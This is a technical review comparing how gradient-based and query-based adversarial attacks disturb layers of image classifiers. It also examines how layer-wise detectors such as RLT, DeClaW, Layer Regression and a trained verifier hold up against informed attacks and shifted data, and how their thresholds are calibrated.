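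The ablations of the two scores suggest another grouping of the attacks. RT needs its error term for FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and Square Attack, but hardly at all for PGD and AutoAttack. LT needs entropy mainly for PGD and AutoAttack, less for Carlini-Wagner, and hardly at all for FGSM and Square Attack. AutoAttack behaves like PGD in both ablations, which is expected because it is an ensemble whose first component is a version of PGD.

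In the revised version, Yun and colleagues no longer assign attacks to particular layers. The table gives the percentage of each attack's images whose LT score or largest amplification ratio exceeds its bound for harmless changes. The percentages are averaged over 12 combinations of network and dataset.

| Over its bound | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ratio only | 93.91 | 99.94 | 75.99 | 79.75 |
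| LT only | 0.01 | 0.00 | 9.56 | 11.37 |
| both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| neither | 6.08 | 0.06 | 14.01 | 8.88 |

PGD causes unusual growth more reliably than any other attack here, and its LT score never exceeds the bound. This doesn't prove that PGD acts in the hidden layers, because one of the ratios covers the step from the last hidden layer to the logits. But all four attacks mostly produce the same kind of evidence in different amounts, which weakens the case for giving PGD a separate mechanism. AutoAttack now looks more like Carlini-Wagner than like PGD, so which attack it resembles also depends on the measure.

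### Naming the attack from one layer

If attacks leave different traces, a classifier should be able to learn to identify an attack from its trace. Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a system called DeClaW, described in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*. DeClaW reads the input to the final batch-normalization layer of a Wide ResNet, a ResNet variant with more maps in each layer. (Batch normalization rescales the values in each map.) This layer's input consists of 640 maps of 8 by 8, or 40,960 numbers.

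DeClaW reduces these numbers to 176 statistics. Some count the values that lie more than one standard deviation above or below the usual mean for their map. Others compare the histogram of all the values with the average histogram for clean images. A second network, trained on labelled examples, uses the statistics to classify the image as clean or as the product of one of 11 attacks.

The classifier often confused certain attacks with each other, so Manohar-Alers and colleagues merged any two with a confusion rate above 25%. Five attacks remained separate: FGSM, BIM, PGD, APGD-CE and one that transforms the image geometrically. The other six became a single class: Square Attack, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, APGD-DLR, NewtonFool (another gradient-based attack) and an attack that uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far pixel brightness has to move. Merging raised the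 average accuracy by 21%, to about 93.5%.

That accuracy is for an easier task, because more than half of the attacks now share a label. The merging rule can also group attacks that DeClaW can tell apart. If DeClaW confuses Square Attack with DeepFool, and DeepFool with Carlini-Wagner, all three are merged even if it can tell Square Attack from Carlini-Wagner. Still, DeClaW almost never confuses PGD with Carlini-Wagner, which shows that some attacks leave clearly different traces.

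It is less clear what DeClaW recognizes. BIM and PGD take the same kind of steps and differ mainly in their starting point, but DeClaW can distinguish them. Manohar-Alers and colleagues ran every attack with a software toolbox's default settings and didn't match the perturbation sizes, so DeClaW may partly recognize a default perturbation size or step size. Preliminary results were weaker on CIFAR-100, with F1 scores of 74% to 96%, compared with 90% to 99% on CIFAR-10. The F1 score combines the share of an attack's images that DeClaW labels correctly with the share of images given that label that really come from the attack. DeClaW also reads only one layer, so its results can show that attacks differ there but not that they disturb different layers.

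### Is gradient-based against query-based the right division?

Square Attack is the only query-based attack that appears in more than one of these comparisons, and it never ends up in a group of its own. The preprint groups it with PGD, DeClaW confuses it with Carlini-Wagner and several other gradient-based attacks, and the score ablations place it nearest to FGSM. The geometric attack in the DeClaW test also searches by trial and error but does stay separate, possibly because it rotates and shifts the image instead of changing individual colour values.

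The network receives only the finished image, so there is no reason to expect query-based attacks to share a layer signature. A query-based attack could estimate the gradient by changing one colour value at a time and then take the same signed steps as PGD. If its estimates were accurate, it would produce the same image and therefore the same activations in every layer. Access to the gradient affects layer signatures only if it changes the size or shape of the perturbation or the point at which the attack stops, so these properties are more promising explanations.

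### One step or many?

The number of steps an attack takes fits the early-late pattern well. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so more of its perturbation can line up with the directions that later layers stretch most than is the case for FGSM, which takes only one step. Wójcik and colleagues found the late blocks most useful for detecting all four iterative attacks they tested, and Gorton and Lewis found that active features increased in late layers under PGD but not under FGSM.

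However, a single-step attack can have its largest effect late in a network. In the ResNet-110 that Rothauge and colleagues studied, FGSM perturbations grew sharply near the end because they had lined up with the direction that the last block stretches most. The number of steps doesn't explain the preprint's grouping either, since Carlini-Wagner takes many steps but is grouped with FGSM.

BIM could provide a direct test of whether the number of steps determines which layers an attack disturbs. With one step of size $\epsilon$, it is identical to FGSM, and with more and smaller steps, it becomes PGD without the random start. If the number of steps is the cause, the disturbance should move gradually towards the later layers as the steps increase, even with the same budget.

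### The budget

A larger budget changes the balance between RT and LT within a single attack. In another of the preprint's ablations, Yun and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 for FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square Attack on ResNet-110. As $\epsilon$ increased, RT's AUC rose and LT's fell. If the two scores showed where an attack acts, the same attack would seem to move from the logits to the hidden layers as its budget grew.

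Yun and colleagues suggest that each layer has a limited number of fragile regions, so a stronger attack uses up those at the logits and has to disturb earlier layers. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a linear final layer, which has no such limit. Moving the last hidden layer's activations twice as far in the same direction changes the logits by twice as much.

A simpler explanation is that larger perturbations usually push an image further into the wrong class. With two classes, increasing the leading logit's margin from 1 to 8 reduces the entropy from 0.58 to 0.003, which lowers LT. RT rises because the last hidden layer moves further from what the early layers would predict. In the earlier toy classifier, clean trucks produce 1 at both layers, clean airplanes produce 5, and the recovery module copies the later value. Suppose the decision boundary is at 3 and an attack on a truck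 changes the early value to 1.2. If the attack stops when the later value reaches 3.1, RT's squared error is (3.1 − 1.2)² = 3.6. If it continues to 5, the error is 14.4, although the early value is still 1.2.

The attacks in the main comparison also had different budgets. The revised version lists 0.05 for FGSM, 0.02 for PGD and 8/255 (about 0.031) for the others. FGSM's budget was two and a half times PGD's, which by itself could favour RT for FGSM and LT for PGD. The different budgets may also explain why the preprint separates AutoAttack from PGD, since most AutoAttack images probably come from APGD-CE, whose budget was more than 50% larger than PGD's.

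But the budget can't fully explain the pattern. The order of FGSM and PGD reverses on DenseNet-121 at the same two budgets, and Square Attack has a much lower RT score than PGD on ResNet-110 despite its larger budget.

### The norm

The choice of norm doesn't explain the main patterns. In tests by Wójcik and colleagues, FGSM and PGD both use L-infinity budgets, but different layers are most useful for detecting them. The late layers are best for detecting both PGD and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, even though these attacks use different norms. DeClaW also distinguishes between attacks with the same norm, such as BIM and PGD.

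The norm may still have a smaller effect. An L2 attack can put most of its change into a few sensitive values, while an L-infinity attack has to spread the change out. Testing this requires L2 and L-infinity versions of the same attack that are about equally strong. In the revised version, Yun and colleagues set the L2 budget for PGD to 0.6, the smallest they tried that left the undefended classifier with no correct answers. This is a suitable way to choose the budget, but their L-infinity PGD, with a budget of 0.02, can reach an L2 size of 1.11, so the two versions may still differ in size.

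### Stopping at the boundary

The toy example suggests that where an attack stops affects LT and RT. If it stops near the decision boundary, the prediction is uncertain and the last hidden layer still partly resembles the original class, so LT should be high and RT fairly low. If the attack continues into the wrong class, LT should be lower and RT higher.

DeClaW provides some of the best evidence because it separates APGD-CE from APGD-DLR, which use the same procedure with different losses. APGD-CE's loss rises as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, whereas APGD-DLR's loss doesn't change if all the logits double. DeClaW groups APGD-DLR with Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and Square Attack, which all stop at or just past the boundary. The revised paper's bounds also support this, since LT alone flags 9.56% of Carlini-Wagner images but none of the PGD images.

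The RT and LT scores support this explanation less clearly. It predicts a higher RT score for PGD and AutoAttack and a higher LT score for Carlini-Wagner and Square Attack. It makes no prediction for FGSM, which takes one step and stops wherever that leads. In the table of six networks, the prediction is right for 12 of the 14 results for the other four attacks. Always predicting a higher RT score would be right for 11, so the explanation is barely more accurate than a rule that ignores the attack.

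One of the two failures is Carlini-Wagner on ResNet-110, where RT scores 99.99%. The attack in that test may not have been the usual one, since the revised version lists a budget of 8/255 for it and the original attack has no fixed budget. The attack was also unusually weak, as the undefended ResNet-110 still classified 47.17% of the images correctly.

### The shape of the perturbation

Convolutional filters respond differently to uniform blocks and to fine noise. A filter that averages nine neighbouring pixels passes on all of a uniform change, but only a ninth of a checkerboard whose sign alternates from pixel to pixel. A filter that subtracts the average of the surrounding pixels from the central one gives no response inside a uniform block but responds strongly to the checkerboard. Two perturbations with the same L-infinity and L2 sizes can therefore disturb different feature maps in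 the first layer, and perhaps different layers after that.

This could help explain Square Attack's low RT score on ResNet-110, especially as its squares were very large. According to the settings in the revised version, they began at 80% of the image's area, or about 29 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image. The first changes after the opening stripes were therefore close to uniform colour shifts. Harmless changes in lighting have a similar effect, so clean training images may already cover some of this variation.

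None of these studies tests the effect of a perturbation's shape separately. Square Attack differs from FGSM in its budget and stopping point as well as its pattern. A better comparison would be between standard Square Attack and the version that changes scattered pixels, which Andriushchenko and colleagues tested for its speed. Both have the same budget and stopping rule, so any difference in which layers they disturb would be easier to attribute to shape. Shuffling the pixels of a finished perturbation wouldn't help, because it would usually destroy the adversarial effect.

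### Which comparisons could separate the causes?

Most of the comparisons above change several properties together:

| Study | Attacks | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | FGSM and PGD | number of steps, budget, starting point |
| Yun and colleagues | PGD and Square Attack | budget, loss, stopping point, shape |
| Yun and colleagues | PGD and AutoAttack | budget, step size, mixture of attacks |
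| Wójcik and colleagues | FGSM and Carlini-Wagner | number of steps, norm, size, loss, stopping point |
| Manohar-Alers and colleagues | APGD-CE and APGD-DLR | loss |

A matched experiment would use one network and only those images that it classifies correctly and that every attack succeeds on. Otherwise an attack that often fails would seem to disturb the layers less. Wójcik and colleagues restricted their tests to successful attacks. The revised version of *A Few Large Shifts* measures amplification ratios on every generated image, which may be why so many Carlini-Wagner images exceed neither bound.

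The experiment should measure the change at each layer directly, by comparing the altered activation with the clean one, and divide it by the change that random noise of the same size causes there. This would avoid the dependence on recovery modules. It could then vary one property at a time:

| Property | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| steps | BIM with 1, 5, 20 and 100 steps | budget, norm, loss |
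| budget | PGD at several values of $\epsilon$ | norm, loss, number of steps |
| norm | L2 and L-infinity PGD | loss, number of steps, final logit margin |
| stopping point | PGD that stops at the first wrong label, and PGD that continues | budget, norm, loss |
| shape | Square Attack with squares, and with scattered pixels | budget, norm, stopping rule |

Some properties, such as perturbation size and final margin, are difficult to hold fixed at the same time. At a given budget, BIM with 100 steps will usually end further past the boundary than BIM with one. Reducing the budget of the 100-step attack until the margins match would make its perturbations smaller, so it would make sense to run the test on steps twice, once with equal sizes and once with equal margins. If the difference between layers disappeared when the margins were equal, the stopping point would be the more likely cause.

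The experiment would also need several networks, including copies of one architecture with different random starting weights. One could train a classifier like DeClaW to identify attacks from the changes at every layer in some of these networks, then test it on a network it had not seen. If it succeeded on new copies but not on new architectures, that would mean signatures are stable within an architecture. To show a fixed signature in the strong sense, it would have to succeed on both.

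## Do these detectors hold up against informed attackers and changed data?

The layer signatures above come from attacks that were not designed to evade a detector. An informed attacker, who knows both the classifier and the detector, can search for images that leave a fainter trace. A detector can also fail without an attacker if the clean images it processes in use differ from those used to set its threshold.

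In the revised version of their paper, Yun and colleagues measure resistance to attack as system robust accuracy. An attack succeeds if it both makes the classifier mislabel an image and escapes detection, and system robust accuracy is the share of correctly classified images on which the attack does not succeed. If an attacker alters 100 such images, changes the label of 90, and gets 60 of those 90 past the detector, the system robust accuracy is 40%. An attack too weak to fool the classifier therefore produces a high figure even if the detector catches nothing.

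### Informed attacks on RLT

The table gives the revised version's CIFAR-10 results for RLT, which combines RT and LT, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Attack | What the attacker knew | System robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | classifier only | 99.27 |
| Orthogonal-PGD | classifier and detector | 33.70 |
| end-to-end PGD | classifier and detector | 20.72 to 23.39 |
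| end-to-end PGD, adversarially trained classifier | classifier and detector | 93.32 to 93.57 |
| SimBA | classifier's outputs only | 97.62 |

Ordinary PGD rarely evades RLT, but the end-to-end attack succeeds on more than three-quarters of images. The ranges cover three ways of balancing the attacker's two aims, fooling the classifier and lowering the detection score. Even 20.72% is an upper limit on RLT's robustness, because an attacker could try every method on each image and keep whichever worked.

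The 2025 preprint compares RLT with other detectors under Orthogonal-PGD on CIFAR-10. BEYOND is again the closest competitor. The other detectors use different signs of tampering, such as unusual activations in the dense layers (DLA) or the statistical traces of hidden data (SPAM).

| Detector | Budget 8/255, 5% FPR | Budget 8/255, 50% FPR | Budget 0.01, 5% FPR | Budget 0.01, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
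| RLT | 33.70 | 80.77 | 75.40 | 99.58 |
| BEYOND | 13.80 | 48.20 | 88.38 | 98.81 |
| SPAM | 0.00 | 38.00 | 1.20 | 46.00 |
| DLA | 0.00 | 28.20 | 62.60 | 83.70 |
| Trapdoor | 0.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 7.00 |
| SID | 0.00 | 1.60 | 6.90 | 23.40 |

RLT does best at the larger budget, while BEYOND does better at the smaller one when the FPR is 5%. The high figures at an FPR of 50% have little practical value. The comparison uses only one informed attack. The end-to-end attack lowered RLT's accuracy by at least another ten points, and it might have lowered BEYOND's by more or less.

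### How much does detection add to adversarial training?

With an adversarially trained classifier, the system withstands about 93% of end-to-end attacks. In the revised version, Yun and colleagues don't give this classifier's accuracy without the detector, so we can't tell how much of the 93% comes from RLT. They do give results with and without the detector for three other adversarially trained classifiers under an adaptive attack. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that RLT caught.

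| Classifier alone (%) | With RLT (%) | Gain (points) | Successful attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84 | 77.44 | 70.60 | 75.8 |
| 12.71 | 74.57 | 61.86 | 70.9 |
| 55.88 | 83.08 | 27.20 | 61.7 |

Detection helps a lot in all three cases, but it helps the most robust classifier least. That classifier makes fewer errors for the detector to catch, and RLT catches a smaller share of them. RLT also flagged about 82% of the adversarial images that this classifier labelled correctly, so many of its alarms were redundant.

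None of the three systems comes close to 93%. To reach 93% with the third classifier, RLT would have to catch 85% of the successful attacks instead of 62%. The classifier in the main test may have been more robust, or the two tests may have used different thresholds or attack settings. System robust accuracy also excludes images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack, and adversarial training usually increases the number of these images.

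### What the SimBA result tests

SimBA, which searches by trial and error, could query the classifier 1,000 times but had no access to the RLT score, so the 97.62% is a result for an attacker unaware of the detector. That figure also includes any images whose label SimBA failed to change.

Yun and colleagues used SimBA to check for gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail because a network's derivatives are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist. There was little reason to suspect this in the classifier, since PGD at the same budget reduces the undefended ResNet-110's accuracy to zero. Gradient masking is more likely in the detector, because RLT replaces each raw score with its rank among clean scores. The rank changes only when the raw score passes a clean score, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the end-to-end attack has to approximate this step.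 A query-based attack with access to the RLT score would show whether the approximation weakened the end-to-end attack, but SimBA didn't have that access.

### Was 33.70% the worst case?

An attacker who knows about both RT and LT can ignore one of them. In the preprint, Yun and colleagues tested this by removing one score at a time from Orthogonal-PGD's targets. At an FPR of 5%, system robust accuracy was 17.11% when the attack ignored RT and 17.20% when it ignored LT, compared with 33.70% when it targeted both. They present the results as evidence that using two scores makes the system harder to attack. However, the results also show that 33.70% was not the worst case, since the simpler attacks cut robust accuracy to about half that figure.

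The revised version reports the same numbers but describes the experiment differently. In that description, the attacker and the defender both use a single score, and the figures compare three detectors, each attacked directly, of which RLT is the most robust. The two accounts can't both be right. Either 33.70% is RLT's result against the strongest version of Orthogonal-PGD in the test, or its robustness to that method is at most about 17%. Either way, the end-to-end results show that 33.70% is too high as a worst case.

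Another test in the revised version separates the score the attacker targets from the score the defender uses. It uses the end-to-end attack with a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 50%. The table gives system robust accuracy in per cent.

| Detector in use | Attack targets RLT | Attack targets RT | Attack targets LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 68.53 | 72.06 | 73.05 |
| RT | 78.75 | 75.56 | 81.58 |
| LT | 47.28 | 64.49 | 46.48 |

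Here each detector does worst when the attacker targets it directly, as expected if the attack works properly. The differences for RLT are only about four points, similar to the variation between runs.

The test also casts doubt on the benefit of combining the scores. RT alone keeps 75.56% under direct attack, seven points more than RLT. If the revised account of the Orthogonal-PGD experiment is right, RLT did better there, with 80.77% compared with about 56% for RT alone at the same FPR, so adding LT can evidently help or hurt depending on the attack.

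### Do the two scores pull in opposite directions?

A common argument for using two scores is that an attacker can't lower both at once. He, Yang and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* for their detector, BEYOND, which checks whether altered copies of an image get the same label as the original and have similar internal representations. They argue that evading the first check requires a large perturbation and evading the second requires a small one, so the gradients cancel. The RLT preprint includes a similar argument that keeping either RT or LT low raises the other.

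In the revised version, Yun and colleagues compared the gradient directions that would promote a wrong label, lower RLT's RT term and lower its LT term, using 1,000 clean images and 1,000 successful PGD images. They measured the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.

| Pair of aims | Median cosine, clean images | Median cosine, PGD images | PGD images with a negative cosine (%) |
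|---|---|---|---|
| wrong label and lower RT term | −0.031 | −0.762 | 99.8 |
| wrong label and lower LT term | −0.070 | 0.088 | 40.7 |
| lower RT term and lower LT term | 0.021 | −0.053 | 58.1 |

The predicted conflict between RT and LT did not appear. On PGD images their median cosine was −0.053, and the middle half of the values ran from −0.160 to 0.130. The two aims conflict slightly for some images and reinforce each other for others, and on average they are nearly perpendicular. Squaring may contribute to this mixture because it makes RLT penalize unusually low scores as well as high ones, so an attacker sometimes has to raise LT to make it look normal.

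Causing a wrong label conflicted strongly with lowering the RT term. PGD images usually lie well inside the wrong class, where a further push in the same direction makes the hidden layers less consistent. But an attacker needs only a wrong label, and can accept less confidence in it in exchange for a lower score. The conflict was also almost absent at the clean images, where an attack begins. It may make evasion harder, but RLT's accuracy was still only 21% to 23% under the end-to-end attack.

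### Layer Regression's flat curve

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested Layer Regression, which predicts late activations from earlier ones, against a version of PGD designed with knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. They attacked ViT, a transformer, so the result may not carry over to convolutional networks. As a countermeasure, they propose randomly shuffling the order of the layer slices each time the detector runs.

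| Budget (steps out of 255) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (%) | 81 | 78 | 79 | 80 | 81 | 81 |

The AUC stays near 80%, compared with 99% for ordinary PGD on ViT with ImageNet images. Mumcu and Yilmaz regard this as a promising result in a very difficult setting, but it is a warning sign that the AUC barely changes as the perturbation budget grows. Every perturbation allowed at a budget of 8 is also allowed at 128, so the best attack at 128 must be at least as good as the best one at 8. An attacker with a budget of 128 could turn any image almost completely grey, yet the detector did slightly better at 128 than at 8.

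Small changes in which images fooled the classifier could account for a point or two. Still, an attack that gains nothing from a budget 16 times larger is probably not finding the best perturbations. The random shuffling could be one reason, since it makes the detector's score noisy and harder to optimize against. The 80% should count as an upper estimate until someone tries stronger attacks.

### A verifier trained on informed attacks

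Most layer-wise detectors train only on clean images. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (November 2026) included adversarial examples in the training images. They copied a trained classifier, left the original unchanged and retrained the copy as a verifier. The adversarial examples were designed to fool the classifier and challenge the verifier at the same time, and the verifier learned to give them their original labels.

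The detection score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's predicted class. If the classifier predicts "airplane" and the verifier assigns "airplane" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. The threshold differs by predicted class and is set to reject 5% of clean images. The measured false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.55%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the system with full knowledge of the verifier. The table gives the bypass rate, the percentage of images that fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

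| Dataset | PGD | APGD | AutoAttack, then PGD | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.23 | 57.50 | 57.10 | 95.63 |
| SVHN | 56.90 | 56.80 | 55.97 | 94.53 |
| STL-10 | 51.30 | 51.20 | 51.33 | 37.60 |

The first three attacks have an L-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD was the only attack in the verifier's training data, but the verifier does about as well against the other two as against PGD. It stops hardly any L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

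The size of the L2 budget, which is 3.0 for every dataset, may partly explain this failure. On a 32-pixel image, an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so the L2 attack can make much larger perturbations. STL-10's images are normally 96 pixels square, which raises that maximum to 5.2, above the L2 budget. On that dataset, the L2 attack is also less successful than the L-infinity attack. A test with matched L2 sizes would show how much the norm itself matters.

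The verifier's 57% bypass rate is still much lower than the rates for the alternatives in the same study. Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked four simpler detectors, including one trained on activations and one that measures how far features are from their class averages, and 97% to 100% of successful attacks got past them. The verifier also seems to do better than RLT, which misses 77% to 79% of end-to-end attacks at a similar FPR. But the classifiers differ, and the attacks on the verifier had to make the classifier output a chosen class, which is usually harder than causing any error.

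Nearly all of the verifier's advantage comes from adversarial training on informed attacks. Without that training, the bypass rate in a CIFAR-10 test rose from 53.80% to 99.80%. The method also uses activation signatures, the typical late-layer activations for each class, to make the training attacks look more natural inside the classifier. These signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but weakened detection. Without them, the bypass rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.23% to 51.07%. The method also requires a second full-sized network.

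A detector with an AUC near 80% can still miss most attacks when its FPR is kept low. The verifier's AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10 was 79.10%, about the same as Layer Regression's. With a single threshold for all classes, it caught 38.83% of attacks at an FPR of 5% and 21.53% at 1%.

### Why the threshold rule works

In ordinary use, the first requirement is that the detector reject no more clean images than the operator intended. For a false positive rate of 5% and 5,000 clean images, the calibration rule in the revised version of Yun and colleagues' paper sets the threshold at the 4,751st smallest score (5,001 × 0.95, rounded up).

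The rule assumes that the calibration scores and a future clean score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The future score is then equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top 250, which has a probability of 250/5,001, or just under 5%. This false-positive rate holds for any score, even one that separates attacks from clean images badly. But the detector must be complete before calibration. Yun and colleagues therefore trained RLT on 40,000 images, used another 5,000 to fix the ranks for RT and LT, and took the calibration images from the separate test set.

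RLT flagged 279 of another 5,000 test images, an FPR of 5.58%. This is consistent with the rule, which limits the average FPR over many possible calibration sets, not the FPR for each one. If the calibration and test images are both random samples of 5,000, the measured rate will typically differ from 5% by about 0.4 points, so an excess of 0.58 points is not unusual.

Smaller calibration sets make the false positive rate less predictable. When Yun and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 calibration images, the rate averaged 5.25% but exceeded about 8.3% in one draw out of 20. With 1,000 images, it exceeded 6.2% in one draw out of 20. They drew these samples from the same pool of 5,000 and always tested on the same images, so their results somewhat understate the variation an operator would see with large new samples.

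### When the images change

The guarantee fails if future clean images come from a different source. In the revised version, Yun and colleagues altered clean test images in five ways and kept the old threshold. They then repaired the detector without retraining, by setting a new threshold on images with the same alteration.

| Change to clean images | FPR with the old threshold (%) | FPR with a new threshold (%) |
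|---|---|---|
| pixelation | 78.78 | 4.88 |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00 | 5.22 |
| blur | 6.46 | 5.04 |
| brightness | 5.22 | 5.36 |
| contrast | 4.68 | 4.50 |

Mild changes in lighting make almost no difference, but RLT rejects nearly four in five pixelated images. Stronger changes also cause more false positives. In a separate test with random noise that left the predicted class unchanged, the FPR was 4.46% at 8/255, the size of a typical attack, and 17.51% at 32/255. A stricter threshold, set for an FPR of 1%, exceeded its target by a larger factor, rejecting 12.38% of images with the stronger noise.

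Recalibration brings all five false alarm rates back to about 5%, but raising a threshold usually reduces the number of attacks caught and can't increase it. The size of this loss is unknown because the results for the five changes cover only false alarms. The earlier test that combined LT with the largest amplification ratio gives some idea of it. Replacing its flips-only threshold with one set on a mixture of crops, flips and noise kept the FPR between 4.26% and 5.61% on all three, but detection fell from 97.76% to 88.41%.

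The repair also requires the operator to notice the change and collect clean examples of it. A failing camera sensor may cause thousands of false alarms before anyone notices. If normal and pixelated images arrive together, the operator needs a calibration set with both in the right proportions, or a separate threshold for each.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a perfectly calibrated detector can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 97% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are clean. The detector catches 97 attacks and wrongly flags 4,995 clean images, so only 97 of its 5,092 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

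The same calculation shows how other conditions affect the alarms:

| Conditions | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms | Real alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% detection, 5% FPR | 97 | 4,995 | 1.9 |
| 97% detection, FPR of 35% after a shift to noisy images | 97 | 34,965 | 0.3 |
| RLT against the end-to-end attack, 5% FPR | at most 23 | 4,995 | at most 0.5 |

At a detection rate of 97%, the FPR would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. The calibration rule needs at least 999 clean images to set a threshold for that rate, and with exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score among them.

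False alarms can also lower accuracy by more than detection raises it. In the revised version, ResNet-110 alone correctly labels 92.49% of clean images and 25.75% of FGSM images. With RLT at an FPR of 1%, the system handles 91.77% and 71.43% correctly. If one input in 1,000 is an FGSM attack, overall accuracy is 92.42% without the detector and 91.75% with it. The detector improves overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than about 1.6% of inputs, or 5.7% if the FPR is 5%.

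This comparison weights all mistakes equally. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, RLT with an FPR of 1% is worth using when a successful attack does at least 16 times as much harm as rejecting a clean image. With an FPR of 5%, the attack would have to do 60 times as much harm. A system that controls access to a building might easily meet that condition, but one that sorts holiday photographs would not.

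When the frequency of attacks is unknown, Yun and colleagues suggest choosing the FPR that maximizes the product of the system's accuracies on clean and attacked images. They prove that overall accuracy can't be lower than this product. For FGSM, this gives an FPR of 10%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it also can't be lower than the smaller one, which is a tighter limit. The smaller accuracy is 84.60% at an FPR of 10% and 88.53% at 5%, so an operator who wants the highest guaranteed accuracy should choose 5%. Both guarantees hold only while attackers are unaware of the detector.
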